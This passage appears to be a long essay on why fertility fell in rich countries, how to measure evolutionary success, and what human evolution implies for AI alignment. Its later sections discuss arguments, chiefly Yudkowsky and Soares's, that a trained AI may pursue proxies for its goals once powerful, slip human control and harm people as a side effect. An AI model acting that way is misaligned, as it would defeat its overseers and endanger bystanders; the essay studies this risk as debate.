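If the two biases are equally strong, the share of people who favor large families eventually settles at A, the share of influence that relatives have. If relatives have 20 percent of the influence, for example, 20 percent of people end up favoring large families. The strength of the biases affects only how long this takes.

With a bias of 10 percent, a society would take between six and seven generations to get halfway from the first state to the second. Fertility has often fallen much faster. In Brazil, the total fertility rate fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, according to Salon's *Soap opera social engineering* (2008). A weak bias could produce such a fast decline only if people revised their views many times in a generation.

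Natural selection also works against the shift to small families. If people who favor large families have 50 percent more children, more children grow up with such parents. With the same weak bias, the share of people who favor large families then settles at about 38 percent instead of 20.

Newson's team tested the bias on 379 women, whom they recruited partly through a newsletter for listeners to the BBC's *Woman's Hour*. Each woman read about a childless woman called Nicola who asks an older woman whether to have a baby, and then wrote the older woman's reply. The older woman was Nicola's mother in some versions and her friend in others. Participants also gave their own opinion of what Nicola should do.

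When Nicola's husband was dying and she would have to raise the child without him, the odds of favoring pregnancy were about 70 percent lower among participants who played the mother. When Nicola's situation was easy, playing the mother roughly doubled the odds, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clear result is that mothers discourage births in bad circumstances, whereas the theory depends mainly on mothers encouraging births in good ones. Playing the mother also had no significant effect on the replies themselves, even though the theory is about what people tell each other.

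Relatives do not always raise fertility. *Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland* found that people whose maternal grandmother was alive when they were 15 tended to have more children later, but its results for siblings suggested that they may have competed for inheritances or spouses.

### Evidence from Polish villages

The best evidence that neighbors affect family size comes from a farming area in southern Poland. For *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014) interviewed 1,995 women in 21 villages and one town. The communities were close together, almost entirely Catholic, and similar in economic development. Women over 45 had 3.8 children on average, far more than other Poles of their generation.

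Women with more education had fewer children, as they do in many places. An increase of one standard deviation in a woman's education was associated with 13 percent fewer children. Among equally educated women, the same increase in their community's average education was associated with 18 percent fewer. The model predicted 3.25 children for a woman in the least educated community and 1.64 for a similar woman in the most educated one. The difference came from women without a degree, who had fewer children where more of their neighbors had degrees.

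This fits the idea that less educated women copied their educated neighbors. Less educated women also had more educated friends in the better-educated villages. But relatives made up the same share of women's social networks everywhere, so Newson's explanation doesn't account for the differences between villages. The researchers adjusted for wealth, population density and involvement in the market economy, but the better-educated villages might have had other things in common, such as better jobs for women.

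Colleran and Mace's *Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use* (2015), which used the same interviews, found that a woman's odds of ever having used birth control were 88 percent higher if a sister had used it, and about three times as high if two of her friends had. Whether her mother had used it made no clear difference, as we would expect if women learn mostly from people their own age. But the interviews can't rule out that women choose friends who already think as they do. The difference in family size was also small. Women over 45 who had used birth control had 3.6 children on average, compared with 4.0 for those who had never used it.

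### Economic explanations in Bangladesh

In a study in the Matlab region of Bangladesh, economic factors predicted family size better than the spread of new norms did. Mary Shenk and colleagues interviewed nearly 800 women and drew on records of about 250,000 people going back to 1966, according to Medical News Today. They sorted 64 possible influences on family size into three groups: child mortality, the costs and benefits of investing in children, and the spread of new norms. They then compared how well statistical models based on each group predicted how many children women had. The models based on costs and benefits did best, whether the team counted all births or only surviving children.

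This comparison depends on what counts as economic. Shenk treats rising education as part of economic development, but Colleran argues that schooling also introduces girls to new people and ideas. If a woman with ten years of school has two children, we can't tell from those facts alone whether she was thinking about school fees or had come to see two as normal.

Comparing women within one district can also miss the effect of a norm they all share. If every woman in Matlab had, in the same decade, come to see two children as ideal, this change could have caused much of the decline without explaining any of the differences between women. The study is good evidence that costs and opportunities matter, but weaker evidence that norms don't.

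### Soap operas and a trial

The influence of other people's families is easier to isolate with television, because it can show viewers a different kind of family without changing the cost of their own. The Brazilian network Globo, the main producer of the country's soap operas, reached different areas in different years. Most of the leading women in its soaps had no children or only one. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, used the differences in timing to compare areas with and without the signal.

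Women in areas that received Globo had fewer births. Their chance of giving birth in a given year was 8 percent lower than average at ages 25 to 34 and 11 percent lower at 35 to 44, with no significant effect on younger women. So viewers seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than started later. The effect was largest among poorer women. The names parents chose for their children suggest that the soaps themselves mattered, not just television.

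Television could reach people who had not learned to read well in school. In the early 1990s, more than half of Brazilian 15-year-olds were functionally illiterate, but 81 percent of households had a television, according to Salon. Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 4.4 to 2.9 between 1980 and 1991. But soap operas could explain only a modest part of that drop, even if every area had gone from no coverage to full coverage in those years.

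A trial may have had a larger effect in Britain. In 1877, Annie Besant and Charles Bradlaugh were tried for publishing a pamphlet about contraception, and newspapers reported the case in detail. The economists Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon found that fertility fell soon afterwards, and that families of British origin in Canada, the United States and South Africa reduced their births relative to their neighbors. The trial had not changed the cost of raising children in those countries. Public Discourse presents the research as evidence that a shock to social values can trigger a demographic transition. The trial may instead have allowed couples to act on a wish for smaller families that they already had but thought shameful.

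### Two pathways since 1800

Countries that started late have followed a different course from those that started early. Itao (2026), in *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, compared birth rates with life expectancy in 237 countries and territories between 1800 and 2020. Most of the figures lie near one of two curves. If λ is the number of births per 1,000 people per year and e is life expectancy, λ·e is about 1,300 on the first curve, and λ·exp(e/17) is about 1,316 on the second. The formulas give these birth rates:

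| Life expectancy | Births per 1,000 people, first pathway | Births per 1,000 people, second pathway |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 21.7 | 38.6 |
| 70 | 18.6 | 21.4 |
| 80 | 16.3 | 11.9 |

Birth rates in Sweden and Italy fell along the first curve, then switched to the second at a life expectancy of around 70. In Iran and Kenya, they fell along the second curve from the beginning.

Itao explains the curves with a model in which parents want their children to produce as much as possible in total. When lives are short, parents do best by spending nothing on education and having more children. Above a certain life expectancy, education suddenly becomes worthwhile and births fall steeply. Countries like Kenya were on the steep curve earlier than the model predicts. Itao suggests that they had adopted schools, or a preference for educating children over having more of them, from countries further along.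 If they adopted mainly schools, parents may simply have responded to a new opportunity, as in Kaplan's investment theory. We can't tell from national birth rates which they adopted.

### What copying does to evolved drives

If people learn family size from one another, low fertility need not mean that their drives have weakened. A man who wants respect might have eight children in a village that admires large families, or become a surgeon and have one child in a city that admires surgeons. He would have the same drive in both places but learn a different way to satisfy it. Learning can also change how many children it takes to satisfy the desire for them, which would explain why the number people consider ideal has changed so much within a few decades.

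Copying others can lead people so far from what selection favored only because they want things like respect and a good life for their children, and rely on others to learn what those require. People who wanted genetic success itself would also copy others, but they would copy methods of raising more descendants, and would ignore a surgeon's example once they noticed how few children she had.

### Whether low fertility can last

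Selection might undo the decline, since people who want large families have more children and may pass the preference on. Parents and their children tend to have families of similar size. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites research on the British upper classes in the 1890s that found correlations between 0.04 and 0.21 for mothers' and daughters' family sizes, and it finds positive correlations in recent generations too. *Intergenerational fertility correlations in contemporary developing counties* reports similar but usually small correlations in poorer countries.

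These correlations reflect upbringing as well as genes. In a 1999 study of Danish twins, Hans-Peter Kohler and colleagues found that genes influenced how many children people had, but that the strength of this influence differed between men and women and between generations. Heritability, the share of the variation in a population that is due to genetic differences, can therefore change with social conditions. In France, the size of a woman's childhood family predicted how many children she had only half as strongly for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*.

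A small correlation between parents' and children's family sizes raises fertility slowly. Suppose one couple has one child and another has three. The couples average two children, but the children grew up in families averaging 2.5 children, because three of the four come from the larger family. If each additional child in a family leads the people raised in it to have 0.15 more children, the next generation will average 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 more children. With a realistic number of childless couples and very large families, the rise might be twice that, or 0.15 children per generation. At that rate, American fertility would take three to four generations to get from 1.57 back to replacement level, if nothing else changed.

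Some groups grow much faster. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that limits its contact with the outside world, numbered roughly 180,000 in 2000 and 400,000 in 2024, so their population doubles about every twenty years. Amish women have about six children each, and around 85 percent of children stay in the community, which multiplies the group by about 2.5 each generation (6 × 0.85 / 2). At this rate, the Amish would be as numerous in two centuries as Americans are now.

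Colleran describes groups like the Amish as cases in which culture blocks the decline in fertility while letting people adopt some modern technology. Their children leave school at about 14 and learn mostly from relatives and neighbors who have large families, much as in Newson's model of a traditional society. But a group with this many children has to find land or jobs for them, and jobs bring contact with outsiders. The Hutterites, a related group, had about ten children per married woman in the mid-twentieth century and have far fewer now. A high-fertility group also stops growing if too many children leave, and the share it can lose falls with family size, from almost two-thirds at six children per woman to a fifth at 2.5.

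Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modeled how selection and new ways of life affect fertility. In their model, people inherit preferences from their parents, and those whose preferences make them open to a small-family lifestyle may adopt it when they see others living that way. At the start, 80 percent of people are open to it. If there is only one such lifestyle and children reliably inherit their parents' preferences, the people who are not open to it have more children. Their descendants eventually make up nearly the whole population, and fertility rises again.

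The result changes if new lifestyles keep appearing. A woman who inherited her parents' indifference to a career may still want to travel, and her daughter may resist both but be drawn to something not yet invented. Selection makes people resistant to each attraction, but by then newer ones are keeping fertility low. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility could therefore last. This assumes that new ways of life will keep competing with children, as schooling, careers and television have, but some might not. A new religious movement that prized large families, for example, could raise fertility.

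The economist Robin Hanson makes a more radical prediction in *On Evolved Values*. He expects that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they value having descendants and will plan accordingly. Someone who wanted descendants directly could work out how to have them as environments changed, so selection should favor such minds over ones with today's mix of desires. Hanson thinks only a very strong world government could prevent this, by nearly stopping evolution, although he allows that selection might settle on an arrangement that also serves other values.

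Selection may act first on traits that already exist and need only become more common. A woman who adores babies, or belongs to a church that praises large families, can have seven children without thinking about her genetic legacy. But if Kolk is right that new attractions will keep appearing, resistance to any particular one will soon be out of date, whereas a person who cared about descendants as such would resist them all. The conditions that keep fertility low would then also favor the minds Hanson describes, but only if some people already lean that way and pass the tendency on.

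## By what measure has humanity succeeded or failed at natural selection's goal?

Anyone who cared about genetic success for its own sake, like the people Hanson expects to evolve, would reach different conclusions about modern humans depending on whether they counted children, copies of genes or years of survival. Their conclusions would also depend on the comparison they chose. Humans have done extremely well compared with other apes, since there are more than eight billion people and at most about 300,000 wild chimpanzees. But most parents of two in rich countries have done badly compared with what they could have done.

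### Surviving children

The simplest measure is lifetime reproductive success, the number of a person's children who reach adulthood. The matching measure for a type of organism is absolute fitness, W, the expected number of surviving offspring per member. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula W = b/d, where b is the type's birth rate per member and d is its death rate. With 0.2 births and 0.1 deaths per member per year, each member leaves two offspring on average.

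By this measure, people in rich countries fall short of replacing themselves, but the decline from their ancestors is smaller than the decline in births. Before industrialization, British women had four or five children on average, of whom perhaps two to two and a half survived. American women now have 1.57, and nearly all will survive. Births have therefore fallen by more than 60 percent, but surviving children by only 20 to 40 percent. The shortfall is much larger when compared with the eight or nine children a rich couple could raise.

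*Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness*, a study of red squirrels, notes that lifetime counts of offspring ignore when the offspring are born. Suppose each couple in two families raises three children, but one family has them at 20 and the other at 35. After 140 years, the first family has grown about 17-fold (1.5⁷) and the second only fivefold (1.5⁴). The growth rate, which in the simple case is the birth rate minus the death rate (r = b − d), captures this difference. But if each couple has only 1.5 children, having them later slows the decline, and after 140 years the early family has shrunk to 13 percent of its original size and the late one to 32 percent.

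### Inclusive fitness

Inclusive fitness also counts what a person does for relatives. *What is inclusive fitness theory* divides the effect of a trait into two parts, which we can write as

−c + Σ rᵢbᵢ

Here c is the number of offspring the bearer loses because of the trait, bᵢ is the number relative i gains because of it, and rᵢ is the relatedness between the bearer and relative i. To avoid counting the same child twice, biologists leave out any offspring the bearer has only because of help from others with the trait.

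Inclusive fitness counts relatives' children only if a person's help made them possible, so an aunt's nieces don't count if they would have existed anyway. If a woman could raise six children and stops at two, she forgoes four (c = 4). To make up for this, she would have to enable her brothers and sisters to raise eight additional children (8 × ½ = 4). Her siblings probably have small families too, so her help to them makes up for little of the difference.

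Biologists disagree about how exact a measure inclusive fitness is. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that other quantities predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models. They defend inclusive fitness because natural selection tends to produce organisms that act as if they were maximizing it. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, thinks its assumptions are probably never exactly true of a real population, though they can be approximately true. But the shortfall of the woman with two children is far too large to be an artifact of the approximation.

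### Share of the gene pool

Natural selection changes how common different genes are relative to one another. If a type makes up a share p of the population and has fitness w, its share in the next generation is

p′ = p·w/w̄

where w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. Suppose there are 100 organisms of type A and 100 of type B. In the next generation there are 200 of type A and 300 of type B. Type A has doubled, but its share has fallen from 50 to 40 percent (0.5 × 2/2.5). If this continues, there will be 400 and 900 a generation later, and A's share will be 31 percent. If the habitat can hold only 200 organisms, a share of 40 percent means 80 of type A, so the type that would have doubled shrinks instead.

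Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, gives a similar example with an ancestral strain and a fitter one that evolved from it. Each starts with a million members, and the new strain has a 70 percent advantage. That advantage is compatible with very different changes in total numbers:

| Conditions | Ancestral strain at the end | New strain at the end | Ancestral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can grow | 2,000,000 | 3,400,000 | 37% |
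| Ancestral strain stays level | 1,000,000 | 1,700,000 | 37% |
| Total cannot rise above two million | 740,740 | 1,259,260 | 37% |

In the last case, once the new strain has replaced its ancestor, each member again leaves one descendant on average, so selection can keep favoring fitter types without populations growing ever faster. A population can even do worse as fitter types take over. Trees that grow tall and shade their neighbors put energy into wood instead of seeds, and once every tree is tall, none gets more light than before.

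Humanity as a whole can neither succeed nor fail by this measure, because the shares of all the versions of a human gene always add up to 100 percent. If every couple on Earth had one child, the population would halve, but no version would gain on average. The measure can only be used to compare some people with others, and the result depends on the comparison group. A South Korean woman with two children has two and a half times her country's average of 0.80, so her genes are becoming more common there. They are becoming slightly rarer in the world as a whole, where the United Nations puts the average at 2.25. Vining's problem about the rich also concerned relative success.

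### Survival of a lineage

A lineage can have a high average number of offspring and still die out, because a single bad generation can end it. In 1927, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a new mutation with a small advantage s has a chance of only about 2s of escaping early extinction. More generally, the chance is about 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. With a 5 percent advantage, the chance is 10 percent if the variance is 1 and 2.5 percent if it is 4. Sperm donation also has a high variance, because the few men whom banks accept have dozens of children through it and the rest have none.

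When conditions vary over time, biologists often use the geometric mean of fitness, because each generation multiplies the result of the last. If a lineage triples in one generation and falls to a fifth of its size in the next, its arithmetic mean fitness is 1.6, but it ends up at only 60 percent of its original size (3 × 0.2). Boone and Kessler's argument that status helps lineages in disasters relies on this kind of reasoning.

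Even the geometric mean is an incomplete measure of a lineage's chance of survival. Smith and colleagues simulated annual plants whose seeds could sprout or wait in the soil, with a one-in-twenty chance of drought each year. A new lineage in otherwise empty ground had the highest expected growth rate when about 80 percent of its seeds sprouted each year, but it was most likely to last twenty generations when far fewer sprouted.

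Small families do poorly by this measure too. A lineage whose members average fewer than two surviving children each will eventually die out if every generation does the same. The Swedish records show no later recovery that would make up for a small family. It is too early to judge the species, because *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while mammal species typically last around a million.

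### Cannell's case from population size

The AI writer Jacob Cannell thinks humans are a great success by natural selection's standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) uses "alignment" to mean that the product of an optimizing process, such as natural selection or AI research, serves that process's objective. For natural selection, he takes the objective to be something like the number of copies of human genes, which rises with population. He puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. This is consistent with the figures for chimpanzees, since there are about eight billion humans and 300,000 chimpanzees, a ratio of about 27,000 to one.

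Cannell counts only extinction, or something close to it, as failure, because he is comparing human evolution with a future in which AI kills everyone. He argues that if intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproduction, we should find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that stopped having young, and we find none. One of his readers replied that there may be no such ruins because intelligence is rare. Humans are the only species known to have built cities, and they have had the contraceptive pill for less than seventy years.

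TekhneMakre, who writes about AI, objected that selection favors genes that become more common relative to other genes, whatever happens to the size of the population. In TekhneMakre's example, carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of A makes every member reproduce slightly less. A spreads to the whole species even if this drives the species to extinction. A gene with the opposite effects disappears, although it would have made the species more numerous.

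For example, let p be the share of organisms that carry A, and suppose non-carriers leave 1.2 − 0.4p offspring each, while carriers always leave 10 percent more. When A is rare, non-carriers leave 1.2 offspring and carriers 1.32, so the population grows. Once about 65 percent carry A, the population starts to shrink. When everyone carries it, each organism leaves only 0.88 offspring and the species is on its way to extinction, even though any one organism would leave fewer offspring without the gene.

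Cannell replied that selection also works on species and on groups within them, and that this favors defenses against genes like A. He is right that species carrying such genes may die out while others survive. But most of the selection that shaped human bodies and minds was between individuals within populations, and it could not act in advance to prevent an extinction. TekhneMakre concedes that selection comes closer to favoring larger total numbers when a species has room to expand. This ends once the habitat is full.

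Total population is therefore a poor guide to what selection favored or what people want. One of Cannell's readers pointed out that cattle do even better than humans by total body mass, and only because humans breed them for food. Farming, sanitation and medicine allowed billions more people to live, but people wanted food and health for many reasons besides increasing the population. TekhneMakre, another reader, argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, and that human numbers grew as a by-product of that power. To learn what people want, we have to look at what they do with power.

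In a later exchange, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), Cannell and TekhneMakre disagreed less about the facts than about which question to ask. Cannell said that in many species most individuals never reproduce, so individual failures are normal in evolution and only the result for the species matters. TekhneMakre replied that it matters why an individual failed. A healthy person who could have had more children and chose not to is much better evidence about motives than an animal that starves before it can breed.

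TekhneMakre also gave up the claim that humans are "misaligned" with natural selection's goals, because natural selection does not plan or prefer one distant future to another and so has no goals. In the revised version, a process selected strongly for one thing and produced a planner that pursues something else. This argument is close to Symons's objection that there is no track for humans to be off, and it doesn't depend on whether eight billion people count as a success.

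### Continued existence

The AI researcher Katja Grace proposes a broader measure. In her view, natural selection favors whatever tends to come into existence and remain in existence. The most familiar examples are genes that copy themselves, but she also includes memorable ideas, useful tools and rocks at the bottom of a mountain. By this measure, humanity could be doing astonishingly well, because it might survive for an extremely long time and spread to other galaxies. But Grace doesn't think people are trying as hard as they could to survive, and she sees a large risk that they will ruin their chances.

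Critics replied that this is group selection under another name. Group selection is the idea that traits spread because they help a group survive or multiply, even when they don't help the individuals who have them. Selection within a group can favor traits that destroy the group, as gene A shows.

The objection refutes only part of what Grace says. She can define success as persistence without claiming that human traits evolved for the good of humanity, and the things we see around us are indeed things that lasted. But she also says that humans were selected for existence, and the critics are right to reject that. Persistence alone doesn't produce adaptations, since a rock can last a billion years without having any. Tooby (2023), in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, says that to explain an adaptation, one must trace how particular genes had effects that multiplied copies of those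 genes in later generations. Humans got their appetites and affections this way, not through a contest among species to last the longest.

Humanity's continued existence is also weak evidence about its motives, because people would have reason to keep civilization going whether they wanted art, comfort, knowledge or as many descendants as possible. If humanity does reach other galaxies, we will learn little from that about which of these its members wanted.

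### Is fitness a target at all?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala questions whether humans ever had a single objective to meet. He imagines breeding 100 moths for a light color, starting with 60 percent of the copies of a color gene being the light version. He breeds from all 36 light moths, 36 of the 48 medium ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones, and each chosen moth passes on 100 copies. The light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The light version's share rises from 60 to 67.5 percent.

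Sotala says it would be odd to describe someone who breeds moths for lightness as breeding for fitness. The fitness figures measure how strongly the breeder favors light moths. The equations are the same when birds do the selecting, so he thinks the same description should apply. Birds in England favored light moths until factories blackened the cities, then dark ones, then light ones again when the air cleared. He argues that if selection keeps changing direction like this, it had no constant target that humans could have missed. It favored particular traits, such as caring about one's children, and most people still have them.

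One reader answered that these traits were not arbitrary. A breeder picks a color and then breeds more moths of that color, but in nature the soot is there first and determines which color survives. Someone who knows that survival and reproduction decide the outcome can predict that soot will favor dark moths. A list of the colors that selection has favored so far gives no basis for predicting what it will favor in a new environment.

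Biologists also need a standard that stays the same while traits change. An eye evolves through a long series of small improvements, and to call them improvements we need some idea of what they improve. According to *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin returned to this question repeatedly without finding a satisfactory answer. Birch thinks inclusive fitness is a good candidate for the standard, because new variants should generally spread when they increase it.

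Comparing people's choices with inclusive fitness still makes sense, even though Sotala is right that selection did not aim at fitness and that high fitness can mean opposite things in different surroundings. A common standard can exist without anyone aiming at it. Companies survive or fail according to their profits, for example, even though umbrella makers may do well one year and ice-cream sellers the next.

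### What past selection leaves open

Even a complete history of human evolution would not fully settle what counts as success. Another of Cannell's readers pointed out that the record fits many descriptions of what selection rewarded equally well. It might have rewarded copies of genes in DNA molecules, copies in DNA or accurate computer simulations, or copies in anything that works like DNA. Until now, humanity's score has been the same by each of these measures. If people someday replaced their bodies with digital ones, they would score zero on the first and perhaps very high on the others, and nothing in the past could show which score was correct.

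Relative frequency and total numbers, however, are accounts of selection's objective that make different predictions about cases that do occur. Biologists can observe tall trees that crowd one another out, and can model genes that spread while harming their species. The evidence favors relative frequency as an account of how selection works within a population. So we can rule out some accounts of selection's objective, even though we can't extend the others to every imaginable future.

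### Choosing a measure

Small families in rich countries do badly on surviving children, inclusive fitness and the survival of lineages, so Cannell is wrong that the choice of measure doesn't matter because humans are a success by any reasonable one. Writers who think humans failed usually compare people with what they could have done, while writers who think humans succeeded compare them with other species or with extinction. We have to settle what we are asking first, so that we don't pick a measure to fit our conclusion. Smith and colleagues give biologists similar advice, since they think the right measure depends on the question.

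In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates two questions that people often confuse: whether people trade genetic success for other things they value, and how good the results would be by a given standard if something pursued that standard only as much as people pursue genetic success. Total population may be relevant to the second question, but the first requires a measure that a person's own choices can noticeably affect.

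Consider a couple with two children who could easily raise a third:

| Measure | What a third child would change |
|---|---|
| Surviving children | Rises from two to three |
| Inclusive fitness | Rises, unless the couple would otherwise have helped relatives to raise many more children |
| Share of the gene pool | The couple's contribution to the next generation rises by half |
| Survival of the lineage | Becomes more likely |
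| Total population | Rises by about one part in eight billion |
| Continued existence of humanity | No noticeable change |

The couple would do better by any of the first four measures if they had the child, so the choice of measure doesn't affect what we conclude about their motives. If they know they could raise a third child and decide against it, they are giving up genetic success for something they value more. This assumes that the third child wouldn't seriously reduce the number of grandchildren they get from the other two, and the Swedish and Albuquerque families give no sign that it would.

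Inclusive fitness is the best measure for questions about motives, because it covers help to relatives as well as one's own children. We should apply it to the options a person knows about, not just to how many descendants they end up with. Cannell points out that Elon Musk is on track for high inclusive fitness, apparently without aiming for it. TekhneMakre replies by asking how many sperm donations Musk could make if he tried.

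Cannell also objects to comparing people with the best they could do. He says the richest people in the world own less than 1 percent of the wealth a person could imaginably have, and nobody calls them failures at being rich. This is fair as a judgment of results. But if a rich man kept turning down large sums for an afternoon's work, we would conclude that he cared about other things more than money.

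## Is low fertility a harmless failure or a dangerous one?

A couple who decide against a third child give up genetic success, but they live ordinary lives and nobody fears them. Some AI researchers find this reassuring and others find it alarming, partly because a failure can be graceful in three senses. People might still partly meet the outer objective (genetic success), avoid pushing any proxy for it to an extreme, or do no harm to anyone else.

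Failing to meet natural selection's objective, pushing a desire to its limit, and harming others don't always go together. A hermit who prays all day has no children and has pushed one desire to its limit, but he harms nobody. A conqueror who burns other people's cities and has hundreds of children meets natural selection's objective far better than most people do.

### The dangerous reading

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares argues roughly as follows:

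1. Natural selection favored whatever spread genes.
2. It produced people who love their children but don't care about genes.
3. While people had little power, loving children was a good way to spread genes.
4. More power gives people new options, and in some of these, what is good for children no longer spreads genes.
5. People then choose what they love.
6. An AI that people trained to do good might likewise come to want things that merely went along with goodness in training, and choose those things once it could.

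To argue that people don't care about genes, Soares asks parents to imagine that their children are about to move from flesh to silicon and leave their genomes behind. He expects parents to keep loving them, whereas someone who wanted genetic success would think the children had lost nearly all their value. He also imagines an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Most people would refuse, but that only shows that they also want other things, such as staying alive. The silicon example is a better test because it separates children from genes and changes little else.

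No parent has faced that choice, but adoptive parents love children who aren't genetically related to them. People do care somewhat about their genes. Infertile couples often go through years of treatment before considering adoption, and Durov plans to leave money to donor-conceived children he has never met. But people seem to value genes mainly as a link to a particular child. Shoshannah Tekofsky, who told Soares that some people do pursue genetic success, wrote that she identified with her bloodline but didn't count her mediocre eyesight as part of it. Someone who wanted as many copies of her genes as possible would want to pass on the genes for poor eyesight too.

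The claim that power widens the gap is true if we compare the number of children people have with the number they could raise. A couple in 1700 who could have raised five children and raised four reached 80 percent of what was possible. A rich couple today who could raise nine and have two reach 22 percent, and a billionaire who could pay for 250 and has three reaches about 1 percent.

The claim may be false for total numbers. One of Soares's readers imagines a spacefaring civilization in which many people still choose ordinary human bodies. If it had a billion times today's population and only one person in a thousand kept a body with DNA, there would still be a million times as many human genomes as today. Measured by the number of genomes, natural selection's objective would be met better than ever, even though nearly everyone had abandoned it.

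Another reader, TurnTrout, objects to Soares's claim that a mismatch between two sets of values tends to grow as one side gains power. TurnTrout imagines a copy of himself who differs only in valuing coffee enough to spend $40 a month on it. Even with enormous power, the copy would presumably want much the same future, with slightly more coffee. So a difference in values leads to disaster only when giving one side what it wants leaves little of what the other wants. For example, a world of silicon children might contain no genes at all.

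Yudkowsky and Soares, the co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Hiscott's *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. One of the book's examples is that humans evolved a taste for sugar because it provided energy, then invented sucralose, which tastes like sugar but provides almost no energy. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that didn't care about people at all would tend to kill them as a side effect of using the world's resources for its own ends.

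Someone might hope that an AI would care about people slightly, much as people care about having children without caring about it above all else. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between holding all of humanity's values weakly and holding only some of them. An AI that spent a billionth of the universe's resources on everything people value might leave them a small but pleasant place to live, but one that shared every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same perfect day forever.

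They doubt that even the small but pleasant place is likely, because desires interfere with one another. Many people want to preserve nature, but if they had complete control over it, they would probably get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive. Similarly, parents who love their children would remove the genes that cause painful diseases if they could, so their love doesn't protect their children's genes.

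Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate, without predicting, many other ways for an AI's concern to go wrong, including one in which it counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes. Their list makes it plausible that a good future requires a fairly specific kind of concern, but we can't infer from it how likely an AI is to have that concern. There are countless ways to build a bridge that collapses, and engineers mostly avoid them. The chance that an AI has the right kind of concern depends on how training shapes what it wants.

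### The benign reading

*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, a forum post, argues that the same facts are encouraging. People invented condoms, but many stop using them because they want a child, and some go through IVF to have one. People could devote their lives to drugs and protected sex, but most choose a few children and a life of mild leisure. They also adopt children, pay for malaria nets for strangers and try to save tigers. The post suggests that human rewards may have a cap, so that having 16 descendants feels no better than three. This fits the evidence that most people are satisfied with two or three children.

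The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, breaks the question down by drive. The essay scores how strongly modern people still pursue seven goals that used to help their ancestors reproduce, where 10 means as strongly as in the past:

| Goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Food, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 |
| Safety from violence and accidents | 9 |
| Friends and family | 6 |
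| Status | 10 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Raising children | 7 |

The average is 8.2. dynomight admits to making the numbers up, but most people would probably agree that these drives are still strong. People might have stopped having babies altogether after inventing birth control, but they didn't. dynomight also thinks it is probably good that people don't pursue genetic success, because a world where everyone was devoted to having descendants sounds grim.

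One of dynomight's readers points out that people accept substitutes for some things but not others. Most would happily eat a calorie-free candy that tasted like M&Ms, but a pill that provides the joys of parenthood without a child seems deeply wrong. If that's right, the desire for children is harder to satisfy with a substitute than the desire for sex, although no such pill exists to test this.

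But a drive can remain strong and still fall far short of its old objective. One reply to the "pretty good" post says that most men pass up a gain in fitness of more than 10,000 percent by not donating sperm. That figure is too high, because sperm banks reject most applicants, but even one extra child would be a gain of more than 60 percent for the average American. By comparison, the ability to digest milk in adulthood gave an advantage of about 5 percent, and the same reply counts it among the strongest cases of selection ever found in humans.

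The "pretty good" post also describes a problem with relying on the human record. Until recently, nobody had the power to destroy everyone, so we can't tell what people would do with it. If people build an AI that kills everybody, that will show their drives were dangerous all along.

### Bystanders and overseers

Both readings can be right. Suppose a landowner gives an island to fifty couples because he wants it to have as many inhabitants as possible in a hundred years. The couples have one or two children each, plant orchards and build boats. The people on the next island are happy to have quiet neighbors, but the landowner's plan has failed. If the couples had ten children each, he would get what he wanted, but the neighbors might have to defend their island.

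Low fertility looks harmless to a bystander for the same reason it looks like a failure to an overseer who wanted descendants. Soares accepts that humans had no such overseer, but he doesn't find this comforting. He thinks people wouldn't obey natural selection even if it could tell them to pass on their genes, and that a powerful AI might be just as indifferent to what people had wanted from it.

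People who train an AI are both overseers, who want it to do something for them, and bystanders, who have to share a planet with it. If it lost interest in its task and pursued a few modest goals of its own, they would be disappointed but safe, unless they had come to depend on it to run their hospitals and power stations. All of its goals would have to be modest, though, because an AI that wanted a great deal of computing power and little else could still crowd people out.

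### Does a mild shortfall stay mild?

Most people in rich countries still have children, so they partly meet natural selection's objective. In Astral Codex Ten's *What can fetish research tell us*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander observes that evolved drives have worked well enough to keep the human population high, even though couples in rich countries now have about 1.5 children, down from eight or more in pioneer times.

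A total fertility rate of 1.5 is about 71 percent of the replacement level of 2.1, which allows for deaths before adulthood and for the slightly larger number of boys at birth. If the rate stays at 1.5, each generation is about 71 percent as large as the last. The loss compounds, so after ten generations only about 3.5 percent of the original number is left, since (1.5/2.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.035. The table shows the size of each later generation, as a percentage of the first, at different fertility rates.

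| Total fertility rate | Next generation | After three generations | After ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 90% | 74% | 37% |
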